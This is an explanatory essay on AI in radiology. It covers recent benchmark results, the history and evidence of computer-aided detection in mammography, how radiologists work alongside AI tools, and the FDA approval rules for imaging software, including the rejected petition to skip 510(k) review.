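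The maximum score is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence. The first gets the other 80 wrong, also with full confidence, and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second says "I don't know" to 60 of those 80 and gets 20 wrong with full confidence, scoring 1,200 − 200 = 1,000. Both are equally accurate, but a hospital could trust the second with far more work because that reader makes fewer confident mistakes.

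The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. Many models lost points for giving wrong diagnoses with high confidence. This problem was worst among models with downloadable weights and models built specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

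The confidence score matters more than accuracy for replacing radiologists. A hospital could let AI report the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor, but only if the AI rarely gives wrong answers with high confidence. The gap in confidence scores may be easier to close than the gap in accuracy. According to the researchers, several models would have done much better by answering less often. The human standard on these cases is also far from perfect, since the radiologists earned less than half the available points.

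### Right answers without the image

General-purpose models can take a different kind of shortcut. Medical benchmark questions often describe the patient, and the description alone may be enough to guess the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a version of which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly when the images were removed. They also changed their answers after trivial changes in wording and gave convincing but wrong explanations. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that newer models, including Google's Gemma 4, could also sometimes answer correctly without the image.

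Radiology's Last Exam is much less open to this objection. Its instructions were the same for every case and contained no information about the patient, so a model had only the image to work from. This may partly explain why models that did very well on other medical tests did so badly on it at first.

*ABRA* (2026) tests whether AI agents can operate the software in which radiologists view scans, mark findings and submit an assessment. When the benchmark supplied the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 for marking them on the images. Without that help, they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 0.25. In the spring of 2026, the models could do the clerical part of the task almost perfectly, but they could not reliably find an abnormality and locate it precisely, which Hinton had expected AI to do first.

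### Generalist models built for radiology

Specialised models have made more progress on that part. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, spent years building programs that each looked for one cancer on CT scans. Each new disease took two or three years because the team had to find and label cases, then train and test a model. One developer wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* ("Hinton was wrong! ..."), a 2026 article by the Chinese technology publication 新智元.

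DAMO and a Zhejiang University hospital then built RADAR, which checks an abdominal CT for 146 conditions at once. The team published it in Science in September 2026. Like CheXNet, RADAR learned from existing reports, so doctors did not have to label images by hand. Earlier attempts to match whole abdominal scans with whole reports had failed because the models relied on shortcuts and missed small abnormalities among the many organs. The developers watched radiologists go through the abdomen one organ at a time, so they divided each scan into organs and trained the model to match each organ with the report's sentences about it.

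In 39,160 examinations at the hospital where the team developed it, RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913. At eight other centres the average was about 0.895. On 27,267 emergency scans, its AUC was 0.904 for 17 conditions that need urgent treatment. In a reading test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, it was more accurate than 23 of them.

RADAR's average performance fell far less between hospitals than performance did in the early studies of pneumonia. The two averages are not quite comparable, because each outside centre covered only 68 to 136 of the conditions, and the team tested the model there on past scans, not on patients as they arrived. An average can also hide a few conditions on which the model does badly. Still, RADAR is strong evidence that one model can cover much of what a radiologist looks for in a region of the body, even at hospitals that had no part in training it.

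*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts the whole radiology report from the images, the patient's earlier scans and the clinical context, so it can use information that CheXNet never had. Models that write reports are harder to score, because two good reports on the same scan can use different words. Claude Opus 4.7 got the lowest score for written answers on the developer's own benchmark, and the developer suggests this may be because its answers weren't formatted like a normal radiology report. Some of the benchmark's images came from a public teaching collection that has since closed, which left 69 usable cases for written answers, too few to compare models fairly.

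### Why each hospital still has to test

Better models are becoming less limited to answering a single question, and broader training has made them less dependent on the hospital that supplied the data. They can also learn to consider the patient's history and to leave cases they are unsure of to radiologists. But developers cannot know in advance how well a program will work at a particular hospital, because that depends partly on how common the disease is among the hospital's patients, which scanners it uses, and which patients it sends to which scanner.

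A program's accuracy can also fall over time, even at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second group from the same institution that included patients from up to 11 months later. A hospital that tests a program only once, before buying it, may therefore be relying on an outdated result a year later.

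Testing is slow when the disease is rare. Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that a program's sensitivity is 90 percent, to within 5 points. It needs about 140 patients who have the disease (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138). In an emergency department where 60 percent of patients have it, that takes about 230 scans. In screening, where 60 in 10,000 people have it, that takes about 23,000 scans, and the hospital also has to find out which of the people the program cleared had the disease. Several hospitals could pool their results to finish sooner, but the pooled figure would be reliable for each hospital only if the program worked about equally well at all of them.

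## What happens when radiologists work with AI

Studies in hospitals have often found that working with AI helped radiologists neither miss less nor finish sooner. Both benefits were possible even with a program not good enough to read scans alone. The program and the radiologist make different mistakes, so together they could miss less than either would alone, and the program might also save the radiologist time.

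### Fitting dozens of tools into one reading

Most tools look for one finding on one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Some companies sell platforms that run dozens or hundreds of models. But as Mousa explains, each model still works separately, so the radiologist gets a list of answers to separate questions, not a description of the scan.

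False alarms add up even when each program is much more specific than the 20 in the earlier example. If a hospital ran 100 programs on every scan, each with a specificity of 99 percent and independent errors, only about 37 percent of normal scans (0.99¹⁰⁰) would raise no false alarms, and the average normal scan would raise one. A radiologist who reads 50 normal scans a day and needs 30 seconds to dismiss each alarm would spend 25 minutes a day on them. For 90 percent of normal scans to raise no false alarms, each program would need a specificity of about 99.9 percent. In practice the errors would overlap, because one blurred image can cause false alarms in several programs. The same number of alarms would then be concentrated on fewer scans.

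The tools also have to work with the hospital's other software. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a program that runs on a separate computer, so radiologists copy its draft report and paste it into their own system. This takes seconds with one tool but would be a nuisance with thirty.

The value of an AI alert also depends on when it arrives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. For the typical radiologist, 99.7 percent of the tool's alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, too late to change the order of the list.

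### CAD in the laboratory

Radiologists had already worked with software on a large scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. Early evidence in its favor came mostly from reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of old mammograms with and without the software's marks.

In one study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that doctors had originally passed as normal. In fact, 31 of the mammograms came from women who developed breast cancer before their next screening. The radiologists found 32 percent of the cancers without CAD and 42 percent with it. But with CAD they also wrongly recalled 24 percent of the healthy women, up from 17 percent without it.

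Any radiologist can find more cancers by recalling more women. If these radiologists had chosen the extra women at random, they would have found about 6 percentage points more of the cancers. With CAD they found 10 points more, a rise from 32 to 42 percent, so the marks contained useful information, but it accounts for only about 4 of those points.

CAD then spread quickly, partly because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid more when radiologists used it. They used it for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74 percent of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

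### CAD in ordinary clinics

In the first large study of CAD in everyday use, published in 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during that time. With CAD, doctors recalled 32 percent more women and performed 20 percent more biopsies, but did not clearly detect more cancers early, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The researchers estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed with cancer because of CAD, doctors recalled 156 healthy women and did 14 unnecessary biopsies.

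NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the seven clinics fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. The share of healthy women who got a false alarm therefore rose from 9.8 to 12.8 percent, an increase of almost a third.

Supporters of CAD had reasonable objections. Only seven clinics had adopted it, and their radiologists were new to it. A 2008 study led by the radiologist Matthew Gromet found that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford two readers, so their realistic alternative to CAD was one reader without help (AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). Later reviews also had conflicting results. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites one in which most studies found that CAD raised both a single reader's sensitivity and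 recalls. The trials that Mousa cites found more recalls but no more cancers.

Lehman and colleagues tested the objections on a larger, later dataset. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, from 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to identify which women developed breast cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
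|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Very early cancers still inside the milk ducts, per 1,000 women | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience did not explain the lack of benefit. The only gain was in very early cancers, some of which would never have become dangerous.

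One result suggested that CAD could do harm. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this comparison. Most of these radiologists used CAD nearly all the time, and the few mammograms they read without it may have differed in other ways. There is stronger evidence for the main result, that CAD produced no visible improvement in accuracy across half a million readings.

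The number of marks helps explain why. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would let a radiologist find one additional cancer per 1,000 women. It would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. At five seconds per mark, the radiologist would spend roughly three to six hours dismissing false marks, and would have to avoid dismissing the one correct mark along with them.

Modern software makes fewer false marks, but radiologists don't necessarily read scans better with it. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of AI for a three-dimensional form of mammography, pooled the available studies and found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the readings of either junior or senior radiologists. There may have been too few studies to detect a modest benefit.

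### When the software marks nothing

CAD can also cause a reader to miss a cancer they would otherwise have noticed, by failing to mark it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with CAD's marks. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that CAD failed on 20 of the 30 cancers.

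The readers found only 52 percent of the cancers. To see whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then showed the same cases without any marks to 19 other readers, who found 68 percent.

| What CAD did with the cancer | Found by readers with CAD | Found by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

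The gap was widest where CAD had marked nothing. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but that evidently did not prevent the bias.

The readers had some reason to behave this way. They had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it marked most of the normal mammograms and left only one or two cancers in each set of 60 cases completely unmarked. A mammogram without marks was therefore more likely to be normal. In effect, the readers were using a tool for finding suspicious spots to rule out cancer, which its makers had not intended.

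CAD did less harm in practice than in the experiment, since real software rarely misses two-thirds of the cancers. The earlier trial, with 50 readers and a more typical set of cases, found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. In the experiment, the researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the films, but the difference remained without them, at 61 versus 73 percent.

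### When radiologists give AI too little weight

A later experiment found nearly the opposite problem. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz worked with the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on CheXNet. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays and state how likely various findings were. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the main result was that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the experimenters call automation neglect.

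A weighted average shows why this wastes information. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30 percent chance of pneumonia and the AI puts it at 90 percent. If past cases show that the AI deserves twice as much weight as the radiologist, the combined estimate should be 70 percent. A radiologist who reverses the weights arrives at 50 percent. To get the weights right, they would need to know how accurate the AI is on this kind of case and how much of what it detected they have already taken into account, which they can't learn from the AI's probability alone.

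Yu, Moehring and colleagues, a team that includes all four experimenters, studied 140 radiologists in more detail in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). Most of them read 30 cases with AI and 30 without. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, and the researchers measured how far each probability was from the reference answer.

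Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The change with AI ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. In two groups divided by experience and specialty, the average improvements were 0.09 and 0.07 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. With AI, sensitivity rose by 2 to 12 percentage points, but specificity fell for some radiologists.

Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit from AI, so a hospital could not use them to decide which radiologists should have it. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more either. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was badly wrong, radiologists did worse than they would have done alone.

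So radiologists in these experiments ignored some good advice and followed some bad advice. Someone who gives every prediction the same modest weight will make both errors. The radiologists lacked a way to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Blood clots in the lungs

Experiments may not show how radiologists behave with real patients and years of practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore tracked radiologists' use of AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30 percent of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those treated. The data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read in one hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The system's eight sites introduced the AI at different times between 2019 and 2022.

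Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84 percent of cases when it flagged a clot and in 97 percent when it did not. The researchers take this to mean that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, but the difference may just reflect how rare clots are. Radiologists rejected a clot that the AI had flagged in 1.7 percent of all scans and diagnosed one that it had not flagged in 1.6 percent. These rates are nearly equal, but disagreements make up a larger share of the flagged scans because the AI flagged only about one scan in nine.

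Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. By the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost none of the flags, while the most sceptical 5 percent rejected about half or more.

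To check whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed, the researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Only 3.8 percent of patients had one, and few of those were cases of disagreement. The published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI flag in about 26 of these patients and diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged in about 48.

| Second scan | After the radiologist rejected the AI's flag | After the radiologist alone diagnosed a clot |
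|---|---|---|
| Both found no clot | 65% | 54% |
| Both found a clot | 31% | 15% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 4% | 31% |

In the 26 cases where the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the second scan supported the radiologist about twice as often as the AI. In the 48 cases where only the radiologist diagnosed a clot, it supported the AI slightly more often. But the second scan is weak evidence of what was there on the first. Patients diagnosed with a clot usually get blood thinners, so the clot may have gone by the second scan, and a patient who had no clot at first may have developed one. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second in only 36 percent of cases. The second scans are therefore some evidence that the radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags, but they show very little about who was right in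 the other 48 cases.

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 10 percent of scans both before and after the AI was introduced, and death rates were roughly the same. The AI may not have affected diagnoses, or it may have helped radiologists find more clots while preventing a similar number of false diagnoses. The researchers plan to separate these effects using the fact that the AI was introduced in stages and that scans are assigned to radiologists almost at random.

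### How much time AI saves

Time saved was also hard to measure in the same hospital system. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, and the researchers suggest that AI may have improved productivity. But 10 scans a month is about one every three days, a tiny part of a radiologist's work, and the number could have doubled just because the hospitals assigned these scans to fewer people.

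Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, used a better measure, the minutes between opening a scan and submitting the draft report. They studied 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had adopted AI for finding lung nodules. The same radiologists also reported CT scans of other parts of the body without the AI, so the researchers could subtract any change in drafting time for those scans from the change for chest scans, a method known as difference-in-differences.

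| Average minutes per draft | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen Hospital, chest | 9.2 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Anzhen Hospital, other scans | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Changgung Hospital, chest | 6.1 | 7.2 | no data |
| Changgung Hospital, other scans | 7.7 | 7.9 | no data |

At Anzhen, AI saved about 2.7 minutes per chest scan by the second year, after adjusting for the other scans. At Changgung, drafting took about 0.9 minutes longer in the first year, though chance could explain the increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists need time to learn to use the tool and that Anzhen's more senior staff adapted faster. Changgung adopted AI later, so the data do not show whether it also became faster in the second year.

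Another possible explanation is that Anzhen had more room to improve. Even after two years with AI, its radiologists took longer on a chest scan than Changgung's had taken without it. The study also timed only the junior radiologist who wrote the first draft. If the senior radiologist spent longer reviewing that draft, the hospital saved less than 2.7 minutes.

AI that drafts the report could save more time than AI that only searches for one finding, because it also takes over typing and dictation. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested such a model at a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. The draft appeared within seconds in the radiologists' usual dictation software, where they could edit it. They averaged 160 seconds per X-ray with a draft and 189 seconds without one, a saving of 15.5 percent. Other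 radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy or writing.

Saving 29 seconds per X-ray reduced the work for the 11,980 X-rays in the comparison from about 79 shifts to 67. But only about two dozen radiologists took part, and they could choose when to use a draft. If they tended to use it for simple X-rays, some of the saving came from the choice of cases. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no similar change, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. Even with a draft, radiologists still spent 160 seconds per X-ray, because they had to look at the image and correct the text. For chest X-rays, their corrections typically amounted to almost a third as many words as the draft contained.

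Results elsewhere vary just as much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27 percent, but also a hospital where AI for lung clots had not shortened reporting times or patients' stays in the emergency department nine months after its introduction. If a 15 percent saving in time per scan extended to all the scans radiologists read, the same staff could read about 18 percent more (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). That would be a large gain for a hospital with a backlog, but American caseloads have grown by more than that since 2018.

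### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on AI for years may become worse at reading scans without it. This loss of skill would do harm when the software failed or was unavailable, and it would also make radiologists less able to catch the AI's mistakes. It differs from automation bias, in which a radiologist who could have found the disease misses it because of what the software shows.

The CAD data show no sign of such a loss. The 107 radiologists who used CAD for some of their mammograms typically used it for 93 percent of them, yet they found 89.6 percent of cancers when reading without it. But some of those readings may date from before they started using CAD, and CAD still left the radiologist to do the whole reading. Software that writes the first draft takes over more of the work. It could affect trainees most, because they learn by drafting reports for a senior doctor to correct,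 as the junior radiologists in Beijing do. A trainee who mainly edits the AI's drafts gets less practice at finding disease on an unmarked image. A hospital could check for this by regularly having its radiologists read some scans without AI and tracking their results.

### When a human check adds accuracy

When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. So if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, giving the radiologist the last word is better than using the AI alone only when the radiologist is right in more than half of the disagreements.

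This gets harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose a radiologist corrects half of the AI's mistakes but also overturns 2 percent of its correct answers:

| Per 1,000 scans | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI alone | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes the radiologist corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Correct answers the radiologist overturns | 18 | 20 |
| Mistakes that remain after the check | 68 | 25 |

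The same radiologist reduces the number of mistakes by about a third in the first case but more than doubles it in the second. To improve on the better AI, the radiologist would have to overturn fewer than about 0.5 percent of its correct answers while still correcting half of its mistakes.

When missing a disease is much worse than wrongly diagnosing it, a radiologist who adds diagnoses the AI did not make could be worth having even if most of those diagnoses are wrong. A missed clot in the lungs can kill, while a false diagnosis usually means unnecessary blood thinners and a risk of bleeding.

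A check is most likely to improve accuracy when the radiologist knows something the AI does not, such as the patient's symptoms or the result of an earlier scan. It also helps if alarms are rare enough for a radiologist to give each one full attention, which was impossible with thousands of CAD marks. Huang and colleagues had their model look for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without showing the alerts to doctors. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, about one a day, and 56 of the 78 did show a collapsed lung. One patient it could have helped had already gone home from the emergency department, and the hospital had to call them back six hours later.

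Having a radiologist check the AI's readings mostly adds cost when the radiologist has the same information as the AI, is no better at interpreting it, and approves almost everything. The hospital then pays for a full reading of every scan and gets few corrections. It could save most of that money by sending radiologists only the scans the AI reads with low confidence, provided its confidence scores are reliable. But a radiologist who must sign every report has to look at every scan, so the largest savings depend on whether the hospital is allowed to have the AI read some scans alone.

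## Approval rules and the required human reader

In the United States, a hospital that wants AI to read scans alone needs two kinds of permission. The FDA decides which software a company may sell and for what purpose. Medicare, the states and the hospital itself set rules for who may interpret a scan. Most public debate has been about the FDA, but the other rules would still apply after FDA approval.

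### How imaging software reaches the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most imaging AI falls in class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

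The company chooses a predicate, fixes a version of its model, tests that version and sends the results to FDA. If the reviewers find gaps, they put the application on hold until the company responds. For CAD, the company has to show, usually in a reader study, that radiologists read better with the software than without it. Mammography CAD looked useful in such studies before it failed to help in ordinary clinics.

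The intended use matters most for replacing radiologists. In January 2020 the FDA moved several kinds of CAD into class II, including software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes the agency's definition of such a device as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". A program that reports scans without a radiologist has a different intended use, even if it runs the same neural network, so its developer can't use CAD as the predicate.

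That developer would probably need the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. FDA then writes special requirements that later products of the same kind must meet. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, took this route in 2018. Competitors can name a device with De Novo authorisation as their predicate and use 510(k), so the first company bears most of the burden. If FDA judged the risk too high for class II, the company would need premarket approval, which requires clinical investigations and, for the first device of its kind, a review by outside experts.

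### Device counts and review times

FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) sorts them by route. The review times below come from *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (Innolitics, 2026), which covers the AI devices FDA authorised across all specialties between April and June.

| Route | Entries on the list | Time from submission to decision |
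|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 (96.2%) | Median 170.5 days for a standard application |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | 328 and 485 days (two devices) |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | None that quarter |

These times leave out the months or years a company spends collecting scans and running studies before it applies.

Radiology accounted for 1,164 of the 1,524 devices on the list after the first quarter of 2026, or 76 percent, according to RT Medical. The FDA authorised 33 AI devices between 1995 and 2015, according to a review that Laurent cites, and a record 331 in 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

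The count greatly overstates how many products could do part of a radiologist's reading. The radiology devices FDA cleared in spring 2026 include ultrasound machines, programs that remove noise from images, and one that measures the bladder. Companies also get several authorisations for versions of the same product. The review Laurent cites found that the 1,016 authorisations up to 2024 covered 736 distinct devices.

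### More evidence for more autonomy

A company selling software that reads scans without a radiologist has to show that the software is safe on its own, including on blurred images and on diseases it wasn't trained to recognise. It can't instead show that the software improves a radiologist's performance.

In a discussion paper in August 2026, FDA described how it might judge the risk of generative AI, which produces text or images. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the central idea is a grid on which risk rises with the software's autonomy and with the harm a wrong output could do. An AI that files a chest X-ray report by itself would presumably be near the top on both, since no one would be checking the report and a missed cancer can be fatal.

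Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the tests FDA is considering, which resemble how medicine assesses trainees. The developer would first test a device on benchmarks covering ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies and deferring to a clinician when unsure. False confidence would count as a safety failure, as it does in the second version of Radiology's Last Exam. The developer would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways. The least demanding is a test on past patients' data. A "shadow" trial, in which the software runs in a hospital but doctors never see its output, is more demanding, and a study that follows patients forward in time is the most demanding. FDA would want more of this evidence for riskier devices.

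The paper only invites comments and changes no policy, but it is a sign that FDA is preparing to assess software that acts by itself. The agency's definition of CAD excludes such software.

### Retrained models

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but machine learning developers want to retrain their models whenever they have better data. A company generally has to file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

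Companies have two faster ways to change their own cleared products. For some changes, a company can file a shorter application called a Special 510(k). FDA decided these in a median of 29 days in spring 2026, and Lunit used one to change its mammography model and the model's outputs. A company can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what it will change and how it will test the result. If FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a developer might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it does at least as well on a fixed test set.

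FDA proposed such plans in 2019, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. Few companies use them so far. A plan was mentioned for only 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised in spring 2026. A June 2026 order may help a little. It formally placed in class II one type of radiology software that takes measurements from images and has a change plan. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026) notes that other companies can now use the original device as a predicate.

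A plan covers improvements to what a device already does. It would not let a company turn a CAD program into an autonomous reader.

### Are American products behind the best models?

Some delay is unavoidable under this system. Suppose a company finalizes its model on 1 January, spends six months on a reader study and then waits 170 days for approval. It can start selling in mid-December, when the model is almost a year old. The best AI score on Radiology's Last Exam rose sharply in much less time.

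The products on sale suggest a longer delay. In September 2026, FDA cleared what was reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Researchers had already been building such models for medical images for years. In June the Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics points to an exception from December 2025, UpDoc, but that product uses its language model only for conversation and makes decisions using fixed rules.

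Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the FDA's rules from that of slow product development. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, sells software outside the United States that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. American rules probably explain much of the difference, because the developer and the technology are the same, though the company has an interest in blaming the regulator.

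Approval rules can't explain why radiologists kept their jobs. More than 40 British hospital trusts use Harrison.ai's software, and most British radiology departments use some form of AI, yet few reported that it reduced their workload, and the shortage of radiologists grew. If the FDA had cleared every product on sale in Britain, American hospitals would probably have had more useful tools and still needed about as many radiologists.

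### The petition to skip 510(k) review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, covering detection, diagnosis and triage, from 510(k) review. A company with at least one clearance for a similar type of software could then have released new products without a 510(k) if it trained users, published information about the product and monitored it after release (Federal Register, 2025). The law gave FDA 180 days to respond, and without a response the petition would have taken effect automatically.

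FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline. Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA said that one clearance doesn't prove a company can develop a different product well, because each disease needs its own data and its own way of establishing the right answer. It also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice if a product got worse. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy.

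FDA had reviewed every device it cleared under one CAD category over several years. It had put all the applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies that already had a CAD clearance. FDA concluded that experienced companies still need checking. Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if everyone fails at first, the requirements must be badly suited to the technology. The holds are consistent with both views. Data on how often a hold led a company to fix the software, rather than just rewrite the application, would be more informative.

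Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include over 200 health systems, wrote that the current rules filter out "under-performing algorithms that could harm patients", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. An earlier attempt to exempt such software had also failed. The health department proposed it in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration dropped it. Officials found no evidence that the department had consulted FDA, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

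Even if the FDA had granted the petition, radiologists would have kept their role, because all four types of software assist a doctor who still reads the scan.

### Harm from defects and harm from delay

A defect in widely used software can harm far more patients than one radiologist's blind spot, because it affects every hospital that runs the software. Suppose a program reads 10 million scans a year, of which 100,000 show a serious disease, and a faulty update lowers the share of these it detects from 90 to 88 percent. The program would miss 2,000 more cases a year. A hospital with 100 cases a year would have about 12 misses instead of 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so the fault could go unnoticed for years.

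Delay can also harm patients. By the same calculation, if the update had instead raised sensitivity from 90 to 92 percent, holding it back for 170 days would have left about 930 patients with a missed diagnosis that the new version would have caught. Harrison.ai gives the example of rural hospitals, where an X-ray taken at night may wait a long time for a radiologist.

Both numbers are based on the assumption that the software's answer decides the diagnosis. With assistive AI, a radiologist catches some of the software's mistakes and ignores some of its good advice, so an update, good or bad, affects patients less. With autonomous reading, patients get the full effect. This justifies asking for more evidence about autonomous tools, but it also means that patients lose more when decisions about good ones are slow.

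Clearance protects patients less than it may seem to. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Some devices, such as those that sharpen images, hardly need such a trial. But a company can get a CAD program cleared by showing FDA that it is as good as an older one, even if no one has shown that the older one helped patients.

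In its August paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, has campaigned for this since 2024. Monitoring could catch the faulty update in the example if many hospitals pooled their results, though in cancer screening it can take months or years to learn which patients' cancers the software missed.

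### AI that drafts reports

The FDA loosened its rules for some text-only software in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software. It exempted programs that use a radiologist's written findings to propose a summary with a recommended diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that "traditional radiology AI" will see little effect because software that analyses the image itself remains a medical device. A language model can therefore help write the conclusion without FDA review only after a human has described what is on the scan.

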